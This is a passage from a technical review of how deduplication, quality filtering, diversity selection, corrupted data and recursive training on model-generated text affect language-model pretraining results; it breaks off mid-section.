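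Embedding-based deduplication removes documents that are too similar in meaning. *SemDeDup* (2023) introduced a widely used version, which clusters document embeddings and deletes documents that lie very close to another in the same cluster. This can catch paraphrases and loosely templated pages that share few exact phrases, but it is hard to choose the similarity threshold. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes clusters of up to hundreds of thousands of documents, in some of which 99.96% were redundant, but reports that a fixed cut-off, such as a cosine similarity of 0.95, removes too much near the boundary. It used a weighted vote instead, which saved many useful technical documents from removal.

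### Early gains from deduplication

Lee and colleagues found that 3.0% of documents in C4, 13.6% in a news collection and 0.4% in Wikipedia had near-copies. One 61-word sentence about wedding design occurred 61,036 times in C4. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters for about two epochs on the original C4 and on two deduplicated versions. After one epoch, copied passages made up 1.9% of what the model trained on the original C4 wrote without a prompt, and under 0.2% of what the other two wrote. The models trained on deduplicated data were no worse at predicting new text. On Wikipedia, the model trained without repeated passages had a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) almost 3 points lower than the original model's, while repeated runs of a smaller model varied by about 1 point.

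These gains did not come from diversity alone, because removing the duplicates also removed a lot of bad text. Much of the near-duplicate text in C4 was computer-generated, identical except for the names of places, products or dates. Lee and colleagues describe the deduplicated corpora as "higher quality data".

Tirumala, Simig and colleagues (2023), in *D4*, started with web text already stripped of near-copies with MinHash. They still found dense clusters in the embeddings, including adverts for Nike shoes generated from a single template. Their method first applies SemDeDup, keeping 75% of the documents. It then clusters the remaining documents again and discards those nearest the centre of each cluster, on the theory that the most typical documents are the least informative. To keep the token budget fixed, they selected a quarter of the documents from a pool four times as large. A 6.7-billion-parameter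 model trained on the selection needed 20% fewer updates to match the baseline's perplexity, and its final accuracy on 16 language tasks was about 2 percentage points higher.

They also tested whether selected text was worth repeating, by training 1.3-billion-parameter models on 40 billion tokens each. Perplexity on held-out instructions and answers was 14.19 after one pass over 40 billion random tokens, 14.37 after two passes over 20 billion random tokens, and 13.85 after two passes over 20 billion selected tokens. At this level of repetition, the choice of documents mattered more than having twice as many distinct ones.

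It is unclear whether the selected documents helped because they were higher in quality or because they were more diverse. Tirumala and colleagues call their method diversification, but they also say that choosing from a larger pool raises the overall quality of the selection. Training on the selected documents also made the models worse at predicting ordinary web pages, many of which lay in the regions that the method had thinned out.

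### When removing copies makes a corpus worse

The clearest case of deduplication changing quality comes from FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token corpus made from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) first used MinHash to remove copies across all the snapshots. Working from the newest snapshot to the oldest, they deleted any document that matched one they had already kept. This removed as much as 90% of the oldest snapshots and left 4 trillion tokens. Yet models with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 350 billion of those tokens, scored little better than models trained on text with no copies removed.

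To find out why, the researchers took a snapshot from late 2013 and compared the text the process had kept with the text it had removed. It had kept about 31 billion tokens and removed about 460 billion, or 171 billion after the researchers took out copies within the snapshot. They trained a model on each set, and the one trained on the removed text scored higher. When they inspected the kept text, it also looked worse, with more adverts, incoherent lists of keywords and badly formatted pages.

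Good pages probably tend to stay online, so later snapshots contain them too, while much spam appears once and vanishes. Suppose that 100 snapshots each contain the same 90 good pages, plus 10 spam pages that occur nowhere else. Together they hold 10,000 documents, 90% of them good. Keeping one copy of each page leaves 90 good pages and 1,000 spam pages, so only about 8% of the documents are good. Deduplication keeps all 1,090 distinct documents but changes their proportions, so a model trained on a fixed amount of the deduplicated text would get mostly spam.

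Penedo and colleagues then removed copies only within each snapshot, which left 20 trillion tokens, including many duplicates across snapshots. Models trained on this text matched those trained on RefinedWeb. Four lighter methods of removing copies across snapshots, based on web addresses or repeated lines, all lowered the scores.

The remaining copies probably did little harm because the models saw few of them. Even if 100 snapshots were identical, with 200 billion tokens each, a random sample of 350 billion tokens would contain each document 1.75 times on average, well below the four passes that Muennighoff and colleagues found almost harmless. A much longer training run would include more of the copies, which might change the result of the comparison.

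To design quality filters, the researchers then used the 2013 snapshot deduplicated on its own as their example of high-quality text, and the same snapshot deduplicated against all the others as their example of low-quality text. Their standard for bad text therefore came from deduplication. One of the three filters they adopted also measures repetition, deleting pages where duplicated lines hold at least 10% of the characters.

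Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) built *FineWeb2*, a corpus covering more than 1,000 languages. They removed near-copies across each language's entire text but recorded how many copies each page had. In French, their quality filters rejected an above-average share of the pages with no copies and of those with the most copies. The filters rejected the smallest share of pages with an intermediate number, and most of the other languages the researchers checked showed a similar pattern. The researchers then repeated documents from the groups with the lowest rejection rates up to ten times each, which generally improved the models. The benefit of more high-quality text apparently outweighed a small loss of diversity. The rejection rate is only a proxy for quality, but it closely matched the results of training models on pages with different numbers of copies.

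### What a quality classifier selects

One widely used quality filter comes from *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project for comparing training corpora. It is a fastText classifier, a simple, fast program that scores a page by its words and short phrases. According to *Recycling the Web* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025), its training examples of good text are model-written instructions with answers, and high-scoring posts from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Its examples of ordinary text are web pages from RefinedWeb. Developers keep the top-scoring 10% or so of their corpus.

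A page scores well if its wording resembles an answer or a simple explanation. Reddit posts counted as good partly because of readers' votes, whereas the Twitter/X experiment defined junk partly by high engagement.

Penedo and colleagues made a different filter for FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb. They had Llama 3 70B rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a small model to predict the ratings. Keeping only pages with a score of at least 3 cut the corpus from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. Training on 350 billion tokens from the filtered corpus instead of the same number from the full one raised accuracy on ARC from 46% to 57%. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and professional subjects, rose from 33% to 37%.

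These are large gains, but the filter and the tests have a lot in common. The rating prompt specified material at a grade school and middle school level, much like the science questions in ARC. The filter also changed the mix of subjects, with more education and history and less business, entertainment and travel. On one set of tweets, the filtered model's perplexity was 192, compared with 99 for the unfiltered model. On Wikipedia articles about mathematics and logic, it was 9.9, compared with 12.7. These results fit Nait Saada and colleagues' view that classifier scores reflect style or domain more than quality.

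Filtering left many duplicates in FineWeb-Edu. In *Most of the data is duplicated?*, a discussion on the dataset's download page, the user underspirit found that 75% of the texts were exact duplicates. Another user counted about 324 million distinct texts among 1.28 billion documents. FineWeb-Edu still beat every other open web corpus that Penedo and colleagues tested. But a sample of 350 billion tokens would contain about one copy of each text on average, so their test is weak evidence of how the duplicates would affect a longer training run.

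### Selecting for diversity directly

Developers can also choose documents for how much they add to the variety of a corpus. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* does this with a *leverage score*. Let $X$ be a matrix whose rows are the embeddings of the $n$ documents chosen so far, each scaled to length 1. A candidate with embedding $z$ has the score

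$$\ell(z)=z^{\top}\Big(\tfrac{1}{n}X^{\top}X+\lambda I\Big)^{-1}z,$$

where $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Suppose that 90% of the chosen documents point in one direction, "prose", and 10% point in another at right angles to it, "code". A new page of prose scores about 1/0.9, or 1.1, and a new page of code scores about 1/0.1, or 10. The algorithm adds the highest-scoring documents, updates the matrix and repeats. The formula contains no measure of quality, so a page of nonsense could also score highly if its embedding were unusual enough.

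The researchers trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens each, drawn from web text that they had already cleaned and deduplicated. They compared leverage scores with the *DataComp-LM* filter and with random selection. They then repeated the comparison with a mixture of 70% web text and 30% code, choosing the code by leverage score. Code loss is in bits per byte, where lower is better:

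| Web text | Web only: language tests | Web only: code loss | With added code: language tests | With added code: code loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 40% by leverage score | 48.9% | 2.56 | 49.9% | 0.625 |
| Top 40% by quality filter | 50.2% | 2.67 | 51.5% | 0.637 |
| Random selection | 47.7% | 2.73 | 49.3% | 0.645 |

The researchers conclude that the quality filter leaves out too much code. Their results support this only in comparison with the diverse selection, because the filtered text still gave a lower code loss than random text. Adding code to both corpora narrowed the gap between the filter and the leverage score from 0.10 to 0.01 bits per byte, as expected if the filtered text had too little code.

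They call quality-filtered web text with diversely selected code the best combination overall. It had the highest average on the language tests, but diverse web text with the same code had a slightly lower loss on code. Havrilla and colleagues described a similar pattern, in which quality helps most on tests close to the training data. A filter built from questions and answers did best on question-answering tests, and the diverse selection did best on a subject that is rare in web text.

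### When the highest-scoring text is the worst

If a quality filter also narrows the corpus, a strict enough filter should eventually do harm. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from the Best, Differently*, found something like this. They rated web documents on 11 aspects of quality, such as coherence, depth and accuracy, and combined the ratings into scores. They then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. Random text gave an average of 63.2% on five tests, while the 100 billion tokens with the highest combined score gave 60.0%. A random sample from the top 700 billion tokens gave 62.3%. (These are averages of the published test scores, since some of the averages printed in the paper don't match them.)

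He and colleagues blame the loss on a lack of diversity, because the top-scoring texts had embeddings closer to one another. That is plausible, but a wider pool has lower average scores as well as more variety, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of diversity. The model trained on top-scoring text also did better than the one trained on random text on the easier ARC questions, 64.8% to 62.7%, and fell behind mostly on tests of social and everyday reasoning. The score may have selected good text that was unsuited to those tests.

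The 11 ratings overlap. A document with high educational value, for example, usually has high information quality too. The researchers' remedy was to turn the ratings into uncorrelated scores using principal component analysis, a standard statistical method. They then took the top documents on each of the first four scores, and less than 2% of the documents overlapped. This selection gave the best result, an average of 66.3%.

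However, the method lets quality vary while raising diversity. If the first of the new scores roughly tracks overall quality, the other three must track something else, such as difficult text that is poorly organised. The selection probably includes documents with lower overall ratings, so its success suggests that a higher rating doesn't always mean better training text.

### Rewriting poor pages instead of discarding them

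A developer can also raise quality by rewriting documents before filtering them. Nguyen and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B work out the purpose of each web page and write an improved version. They kept the top 10% of the rewrites, as ranked by their own classifier, and mixed them with the top 10% of the original pages. About 82% of the rewrites in the mixture came from pages that the usual filter would have discarded.

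Adding the rewrites raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on 22 tasks from 42.0 to 44.5, on a scale where guessing scores zero, and its MMLU accuracy from 32.6% to 44.7%. But models trained only on rewrites did worse than models trained on filtered original pages, scoring 27.0 against 28.9 at 1 billion parameters and 31.7 against 36.2 at 3 billion.

The researchers measured lexical diversity by counting distinct pairs of words. In samples with the same number of tokens, the filtered original pages had the most distinct pairs, and the rewrites had slightly fewer, but still slightly more than three other kinds of synthetic text. So rewriting did not greatly reduce the variety of wording. A plot of the embeddings also showed the rewrites in a somewhat different region from the original pages, which suggests that mixing the two covers more than either does alone.

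Rewriting changes more than quality, though. The much larger model that rewrote the pages often added material of its own when a page was short or disjointed, so some of the gain may come from that added knowledge. The mixture also had twice as many distinct tokens as the filtered pages alone, so with a fixed token budget, the models trained on it for two passes instead of four.

### A stricter filter or more distinct text

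Nguyen and colleagues also ran comparisons on original pages alone, and these come closer to separating the strictness of a filter from the amount of distinct text. They varied the filter and the size of the pool while keeping the token budget the same for each size of model. These are the average scores on the 22 tasks:

| Original pages | Passes | 1B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% of the pool | 4 | 28.9 | 36.2 |
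| Top 20% of the pool | 2 | 28.2 | 36.3 |
| Top 10% of a pool twice as large | 2 | 29.4 | 36.9 |
| Top 20% of a pool twice as large | 1 | 29.1 | 36.0 |

The second and third rows have the same number of distinct tokens and passes, and scores were 1.2 points higher with the stricter filter in the smaller model and 0.6 points higher in the larger. The first and third rows use the same filter, and doubling the distinct text added 0.5 points in the smaller model and 0.7 in the larger. With one score per condition, differences this small are only suggestive, but neither stricter filtering nor more distinct text clearly matters more.

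Even the comparison between the second and third rows doesn't isolate quality. The stricter filter probably selects a narrower range of styles and subjects, and it selects text that looks more like the questions and answers in the tests. The benefit of better text alone could therefore be larger than 1.2 points, if the narrowing did harm, or smaller, if the resemblance to the tests helped. When a filtered corpus is less varied but trains a better model, we can infer only that any harm from the lost variety was smaller, on those tests, than the benefit of the other changes.

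The models in these filtering experiments were trained from scratch on a fixed budget, so every bad page took the place of a better one. Filtering could therefore raise scores even if the models merely learned nothing from bad pages. This means a gain from filtering also doesn't show that bad text can damage a finished model, the effect reported in the junk experiments.

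## Experiments that change one property and hold the other nearly fixed

Filtering a web corpus changes its quality, subjects and style at once. Researchers can come closer to changing only one property by writing the training text themselves or damaging real text according to a fixed rule. The results of such experiments seem to conflict. In one, varied junk did great harm, while repetitive junk did none. In another, models failed because the contexts in their training text varied too little.

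### Varied junk and repetitive junk

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on short biographies of invented people to measure how many facts a model can store. Each person had a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. Each attribute had 50 sentence templates, so the same facts could appear many times in different words.

The information in the details is easy to count because they are random. There are 67,200 possible birth dates, for example, so a date holds $\log_2 67{,}200$, or about 16 bits. A whole biography holds about 47.6 bits, not counting the name. Models learned about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit per parameter when it appeared 100 times.

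Allen-Zhu and Li then diluted the useful biographies with junk, meaning biographies of people who did not appear in the test. Junk made up seven-eighths of the tokens. They trained for eight times as long so that each useful fact still appeared 100 times. The junk described 100 million people in one version and only 1,000 in the other. They also tried putting a special token at the start of every useful biography.

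These are the amounts of useful knowledge the models stored per parameter, as a share of what they stored after 100 appearances without junk (a dash marks a combination without a reported result):

| Appearances of each useful fact | Varied junk | Varied junk, useful text marked | Repetitive junk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 50% | 100% |
| 300 | 33% | 100% | – |
| 600 | 67% | – | – |
| 1,000 | 77% | – | – |

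With varied junk, the models stored a twentieth as much as models trained without junk. Longer training recovered most of this loss, but the last row understates what remained, because a model without junk stores twice as much after 1,000 appearances as after 100. At equal exposure, varied junk still reduced capacity by more than half, while repetitive junk did not reduce it.

The number of times each junk person appears may explain this. With 50,000 useful people, training includes 5 million useful biographies and 35 million junk ones. If the junk describes 1,000 people, each appears 35,000 times. Their details come to fewer than 50,000 bits, so the model soon memorises them, after which the junk barely changes its weights. If the junk describes 100 million people, most never appear and few appear more than once. (Allen-Zhu and Li give an even lower average, which apparently leaves out the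 factor of seven.) The model cannot learn facts it sees once, so it keeps making errors on the junk, and the corrections keep disturbing what it is learning about the useful people. This explanation fits the experiments on repeated documents, where a pool small enough to memorise easily also did little harm.

The special token removed most of the damage, even though the models were given no explanation of what it meant. They learned that facts after the token come up again and are worth storing. Allen-Zhu and Li compare it to a domain name such as wikipedia.org at the top of a page. Much of the harm therefore came from the models' failure to distinguish facts that would recur from the varied junk, not just from the junk filling their capacity.

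This result contradicts the simple claim that low diversity harms a model. The junk about 1,000 people was harmless, though it was far less diverse than the junk about 100 million. The comparison also holds quality fixed unusually well, because both kinds of junk use the same templates and the same kinds of facts. A rater would give both kinds, and the useful biographies, the same score. So although Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that data quality is crucial, they did not vary the quality of documents in the usual sense. The varied junk was well written and no less true than the rest, but its facts appeared too rarely for the model to learn them.

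This 2024 result comes from GPT-2-style models trained from scratch only on biographies. It concerns stored facts, not reasoning or safety.

### Useful facts in too few contexts

Allen-Zhu and Li also varied the wording of the useful text. The models stored slightly less when each person had one fixed biography that appeared 1,000 times than when the wording changed. In earlier work, the same researchers had found a much larger harm from fixed wording. They fine-tuned a model on questions about half of the people and then asked it about the other half. Models trained on fixed biographies could recite the facts but could answer almost no questions about them.

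Different wordings of a fact helped the models, but more variety was not always better. When Llama 2 wrote 40 versions of each biography, models again stored slightly less, and the loss was larger in small models. Allen-Zhu and Li attribute this loss to the irrelevant details that Llama 2 added, which differed from version to version and took up capacity.

*Facts in Stats* isolates the effect of context in a much smaller setting. A fact is a pair of tokens, such as a country and its capital. A template randomly generates a 50-token sequence from three filler tokens, with two slots for the fact. The researchers used 100 facts and 10 templates, and varied the number of templates each fact appeared in from one to nine, while every fact and every template still appeared about equally often. The vocabulary and the frequency of each token therefore stayed nearly the same, so a type-token ratio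 would not have detected the change.

They then tested each fact in the templates where it had not appeared during training. The models usually failed to recall facts they had seen in only one or two templates, although they recalled these facts almost perfectly in the familiar templates. Training for up to 30,000 steps did not help. But when every template had its slots in the same positions, the models could find the fact by its position, and low diversity delayed learning only slightly.

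After 3,000 steps, a moderate number of templates still worked best, but by 16,000 steps the most varied facts worked just as well. Low diversity would have looked better throughout the early stages if the test had used familiar templates, because models learned the pairs fastest when the contexts changed least.

Another experiment addresses whether narrow text can damage a model that already works. The researchers took a model whose facts had each appeared in nine templates and trained it further on text where each fact appeared in only one. When they froze everything except the output layer, the model still recalled facts in new templates. When they let the rest of the model change too, this recall got worse. The new text had no errors and was no worse written, so its only flaw was low diversity. But the model had only four layers and a vocabulary of about 200 tokens, and the harmful text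 tied the tested facts to single contexts, whereas ordinary junk text may have nothing to do with the facts in a test.

### Choosing real sentences for their rare words

Estève, Servan and colleagues (2026), in *A Diversity Diet for a Healthier Model*, varied lexical diversity in real French text. They trained versions of ModernBERT, a 200-million-parameter model that fills in hidden words instead of continuing a text. Every corpus started with the same 105 million words, drawn at random from a 2.4-billion-word collection that included French Wikipedia. The researchers then added either random sentences or sentences that raised the entropy of the word frequencies,

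$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the corpus made up by word $i$. Entropy goes up when rare words take a larger share. The selection program looked through the candidates in order, waited until it had found a set number of sentences that raised $H$, and kept the best of them. It replaced numbers, web addresses and non-French characters with placeholders first, which stopped the most obvious noise from counting as diversity.

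At about 150 million words, the diverse corpus had an entropy of 8.21 and the random one 7.61. If these figures are in nats, as seems likely, they correspond to about 3,700 and 2,000 equally common words. All these models received the same amount of computation.

The researchers tested the models on six language tasks in two ways. When they fine-tuned the whole model for each task, neither kind of corpus had a clear advantage. When they froze the model and trained only a small classifier on top of it, diversity helped markedly on two tasks, MEDIA and MultiATIS++, which involve labelling the words of a sentence:

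| Approximate corpus size (words) | MEDIA, random | MEDIA, diverse | MultiATIS++, random | MultiATIS++, diverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 51.9 | 61.5 | 80.2 | 84.3 |
| 240 million | 59.7 | 61.7 | 84.4 | 86.4 |
| 400 million | 60.3 | 59.1 | 84.0 | 84.5 |

A model trained on only the shared 105 million words scored 50.4 on MEDIA. Adding about 45 million words of randomly sampled text raised the score by 1.5 points, while adding about 42 million words of diverse sentences raised it by 11.1. The advantage of diverse sentences disappeared at 400 million words, probably because a random sample of that size already contains enough rare words. Lexical diversity therefore mattered on two tasks when text was scarce, and full fine-tuning made up for the lack of it.

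It is less certain that quality stayed fixed. Sentences full of rare words may come more often from technical or encyclopedic writing, and Estève and colleagues did not rate the sentences for quality. They note that more varied vocabulary may also bring more varied grammar and meaning. They trained only one model on each corpus, so the differences could partly reflect chance in pretraining.

### Quality tiers of the same size

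Other experiments instead change quality while keeping the amount of distinct text the same. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) took 1 billion distinct tokens from each of three quality tiers of Nemotron-CC, a large web corpus. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on each set for 96 epochs. Some were ordinary language models, and others were diffusion models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens in any order. Both kinds did substantially better on benchmarks when trained on higher-quality text, and the ordinary models seemed more sensitive to quality.

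The numbers of distinct tokens and passes were equal, so neither can explain the gain. But equal numbers of tokens don't guarantee equal diversity, and the researchers did not report how varied each tier was. The low tier may contain more templated pages. Chai and Xiong found that predictable text loses value faster when repeated, and 96 epochs is far beyond the point where repetition starts to hurt performance. Some of the apparent effect of quality could therefore come from differences in how quickly the tiers lose value when repeated.

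The ranking also depended on the measure. The high tier did best on benchmarks, but the *medium* tier gave the lowest loss on held-out web pages from C4. Ni and colleagues think that after many epochs a model becomes overconfident, which raises its loss without necessarily changing its choice of answer. In another of their runs, with 1.5 billion distinct tokens and 64 epochs, the loss rose on both right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, but it kept rising faster on the wrong ones. The medium tier may also have had the lowest loss on C4 just because its text is more like ordinary C4 pages.

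In *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models*, Seto, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2025) varied quality together with one kind of diversity, the mix of languages. Their low-quality text was mC4, a web corpus with an average score of 0.023 from the *DataComp-LM* classifier, and their high-quality text was FineWeb-Edu, which averaged 0.113. Both were in English, and they used French translations to change the language while keeping the content.

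After 200,000 training steps, 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on high-quality English and French scored within about 1 percentage point of those trained on high-quality English alone. So did models trained on a mix of high- and low-quality English. Mixing both languages and qualities lowered scores on English tests by about 2 points, and training only on low-quality text lowered scores more than any of these mixtures. After 30,000 steps, mixing languages or mixing qualities each lowered scores by 2 to 2.5 points. As in the experiment with artificial facts, variety lowered scores more when training was short.

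These results suggest that poor text does more harm than a second language. They don't show that poor text does harm at a fixed level of semantic diversity, because mC4 and FineWeb-Edu also differ in their range of subjects and in their resemblance to the tests. The quality label also depends on the test. In a further experiment with a Chinese exam, Seto and colleagues labelled the English FineWeb-Edu "low", although it was high quality for another test. They labelled a Chinese corpus built in the same way "high", because it covers more of the exam's subject matter.

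### Random corruption

Adding errors to a corpus gives much tighter control over quality. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, took text from C4, picked a share of the documents, and replaced half of the tokens in each with random tokens. They defined the quality $Q$ as the share of documents they left alone and tried seven values from 1 to 0.5. At $Q=0.5$, a quarter of all tokens were random. They trained a small Llama-style model once through 0.1, 1 or 10 billion tokens, three times for each setting, which makes 63 runs. To the results they fitted a formula for the loss $L$ of a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens:

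$$L=E+A\,N^{-\alpha}+B\,D^{-\beta}\,Q^{-\gamma}.$$

The remaining letters stand for constants. Without the factor $Q^{-\gamma}$, this is a standard law for how loss falls as models and corpora grow.

These are their average losses on clean held-out text:

| Training tokens | No corruption | Half of documents corrupted | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 4.40 | 4.70 | 0.30 |
| 1 billion | 3.82 | 3.95 | 0.13 |
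| 10 billion | 3.58 | 3.67 | 0.09 |

The fitted value of $\gamma$ was about 0.40. Subramanyam and colleagues take a value below 1 as a sign that models are robust, with the effective amount of data falling more slowly than quality. But the data term also contains $D^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ also about 0.40. To find the amount of clean data that would give the same loss, set $D_{\text{eff}}^{\beta}=D^{\beta}Q^{\gamma}$, which gives

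$$D_{\text{eff}}=D\,Q^{\gamma/\beta}\approx D\,Q.$$

Effective data therefore falls in proportion to quality. A corpus in which half of the documents are corrupt is about as useful as a clean corpus half its size, as if the corrupted documents neither helped nor harmed the model. They may have done slight harm at 10 billion tokens, where the measured rise was 0.09 and the fitted law gives 0.05. In a parallel experiment on translation, the researchers replaced half of the tokens with blanks. There $\gamma/\beta$ was about 0.7, so a half-corrupted corpus was about as useful as a clean one 62% of its size, which means the damaged sentence pairs still helped somewhat.

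Random tokens lower a corpus's quality but also raise its diversity. The tokenizer has 128,256 entries, so a token chosen at random carries about 17 bits, while an ordinary token carries about 5 bits for a model with a loss of 3.58 nats. The corrupted corpora would therefore compress less well and count as more diverse. Low lexical diversity can't have raised the loss, but a shortage of distinct useful text could have, because each corrupted document replaced a good one.

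The theory behind the law also mixes the two properties. Subramanyam and colleagues suggest that $Q$ could combine noise, narrow coverage, repetition and the share of synthetic text in one number. They tested only noise, so the fitted exponent doesn't measure the effects of the other three.

### How models cope with wrong answers

In *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, Peng and Jin (2025) trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on web pages. They left the input text intact but replaced some of the tokens the model had to predict with random ones. In their main experiment, they lengthened training so that the model received the same number of correct tokens in every condition. With half of the targets wrong, the loss on clean text rose from 2.87 to 3.59, which Peng and Jin call a modest increase.

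Most of it doesn't reflect lost knowledge at all. Suppose a share $e$ of the targets is random, and let $p$ be the correct probability of a token and $V$ the size of the vocabulary. The best prediction for such data is

$$(1-e)\,p+\frac{e}{V}.$$

A model that learned this perfectly would give sensible tokens only half their usual probability when $e=0.5$. Its loss on clean text would rise by nearly $-\ln(1-e)=\ln 2$, or 0.69, and the measured rise was 0.72. Halving the probability of every sensible token barely changes their order, so a multiple-choice test might have shown hardly any decline.

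The same calculation fits a second experiment, in which the total amount of training stayed fixed and wrong targets replaced right ones:

| Share of wrong targets | Measured rise in loss | Largest rise from cautious prediction alone |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 23% | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 33% | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0.79 | 0.69 |

The small remainder is about what one would expect from having fewer correct tokens to learn from.

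It also helps to explain the smaller increases in loss in the previous experiment. With a quarter of the tokens random, the same caution would have raised loss by up to 0.29 if the models could not distinguish corrupted documents from clean ones. After 10 billion tokens, loss had risen by only 0.09. Half-random documents are easy to recognise after a few words, so the models probably applied this caution only to those documents. The garbled context would then identify the kind of document, as Allen-Zhu and Li's special token does.

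Peng and Jin attribute the robustness to random errors cancelling out. They compared the gradients from individual examples in an untrained GPT-2. Gradients from pairs of clean examples had an average cosine similarity of 0.52, and those from corrupted examples were unrelated to each other and to the clean ones. Averaging over a batch thus strengthens the clean signal more than the noise. (With a third or more of the targets wrong, training failed at the normal batch size, and the researchers had to use batches 2 to 12 times larger.)

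If this is right, errors should do more harm when they are all alike. Peng and Jin tested this on image classifiers, using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one version, each wrong label was random. In the other, a given class always received the same wrong label. With a third of the labels wrong, accuracy was nearly the same, at 89.2% for random errors and 88.0% for consistent ones. With half wrong, it was 85.4% and 40.7%. At that point the consistent wrong label was as common as the right one, so even a perfect learner would have to guess between them.

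Both versions had the same images and the same share of wrong labels, and differed only in how varied the errors were. This makes the experiment a rare clean example of an interaction between quality and diversity. It is less clear whether language models behave the same way. Peng and Jin trained translation and summarisation models on plausible wrong outputs from a partly trained model. Replacing half of the correct outputs raised the loss from 2.55 to 3.35 in translation and from 3.39 to 3.99 in summarisation. But they did not run the same tasks with random errors, and the corrupted sets contained half as many correct examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the increase came from the errors being similar.

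### Which part of the corpus is repetitive

The results conflict much less once we separate the parts of a corpus by their relation to the test:

| Part of the corpus | If it is varied | If it is repetitive |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that the test asks about | The model can use them in new contexts, after enough training | The model recalls them only in familiar contexts |
| Material unrelated to the test | It slows the learning of useful facts, unless the model can recognise it | It does little harm if the model can memorise it cheaply |
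| Wrong answers to the test's questions | They largely cancel out | They can override the right answer once they are as common |

Low diversity is harmful in the first and third rows but harmless, or even preferable, in the second. A diversity score for the whole corpus combines all three, so it can't predict the outcome. Allen-Zhu and Li's worst mixture would have scored as more diverse than their harmless one on almost any measure.

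For the tests that Xing and colleagues used, Twitter/X posts mostly belong in the second row, since few posts discuss grade-school science or contain long documents to search. In that row more variety means more harm, and the short, popular posts did include many more distinct texts than the control posts. The direction of the effect therefore fits, but the mechanism is harder to apply here. Varied junk slowed the learning of useful facts in the same training stream, and the junk-trained Llama had no such facts to learn. It also had plenty of spare capacity. Even at 17 bits per token, 1.22 million tokens hold about 21 million bits, and a model with 8 billion parameters could store about 16 billion bits at Allen-Zhu and Li's rate of 2 bits per parameter.

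The model in that experiment lost abilities it already had, and this loss is what needs explaining. Of the experiments above, only the continued training in *Facts in Stats* caused such a loss, using text that was narrow but not low-quality. No comparable run continued training a working model on low-quality text that was equally varied.

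## Evidence from training on model-generated text

When language models train on text that other language models wrote, both the quality and the diversity of the text can fall. In a typical experiment, researchers train a model, have it write a new corpus, train the next model on that corpus, and repeat. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) started this process from hundreds of different human corpora and estimated how well the quality and the diversity of the human text each predicted the decline.

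### How variety disappears

*Model collapse* is the loss of quality or variety in models trained repeatedly on model-generated text. A toy example shows how it starts. Suppose a human corpus has 1,000 documents, all different, and a "model" can only pick documents at random from its corpus and copy them. If it writes 1,000 documents, it will pick some several times and others never. The chance that it misses a given document is

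$$\Big(1-\frac{1}{1000}\Big)^{1000}\approx 0.37,$$

so about 632 different documents survive. The next model trains only on those, so it can't write any of the lost ones. About 469 survive the second round and 374 the third.

None of these documents gets worse, so this kind of collapse lowers diversity and leaves quality alone.

Real models lose rare cases in the same way. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how each generation samples unusual events and wordings less often and loses a little more of them, until the output is repetitive. Real models also make mistakes, which the next model learns. *SynthSentry* (2026) cites evidence that factual accuracy declines more than fluency during collapse, so a rater who looks mainly at style could miss much of the loss of quality.

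Shumailov and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem in 2024 with their *Nature* paper *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. In later experiments, keeping some human text in the corpus limited the damage because it let lost material return. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) tested this by repeatedly fine-tuning a 125-million-parameter model on Wikipedia text. With no human text after the start, diversity fell almost to zero and the model got steadily worse at predicting real articles. The model did not collapse when every round included 10% human text.

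Ten percent human text is probably not always enough. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) cites work in which small fixed shares of human text failed to stop the decline. Diversity may not even fall steadily as the share of synthetic text rises. On Wikipedia text, Kovač and colleagues found the largest losses of diversity at intermediate shares. They suspect that a model learns more readily from synthetic text because it resembles the model's own output. With a half-and-half mixture, the model would then learn little from the human half and mostly from a small pool of synthetic text. A simple simulation with this bias built in produced the same pattern.

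### Quality and diversity in one regression

Kovač and colleagues used four collections of human text: Wikipedia, two sets of Reddit posts, and a set called 100M_tweets, which Xing and colleagues may also have used. They took 200 clusters of texts from each collection and used each of the 800 clusters as the human corpus for two chains, one with a synthetic share of one eighth and the other with a share of one quarter, for a total of 1,600 chains.

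Every chain ran for 20 generations. In each generation, the researchers fine-tuned a fresh base model with 1 to 2 billion parameters and had it write new texts. They then compared the quality and semantic diversity of the final texts with those of the texts produced after the first round of fine-tuning. Llama 3.3 70B rated quality from 0 to 100, and the researchers calculated semantic diversity from distances between embeddings.

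They then fitted linear regressions that predicted how much quality or diversity a chain retained from six properties of its human text. These were lexical diversity, semantic diversity, quality, average length, how positive the tone was, and how closely the spread of meanings resembled a single bell-shaped cloud. Each coefficient estimates the effect of one property with the other five held fixed. These are four of the six coefficients for retained *quality*. For the separate collections, the first number is for a synthetic share of an eighth and the second for a quarter:

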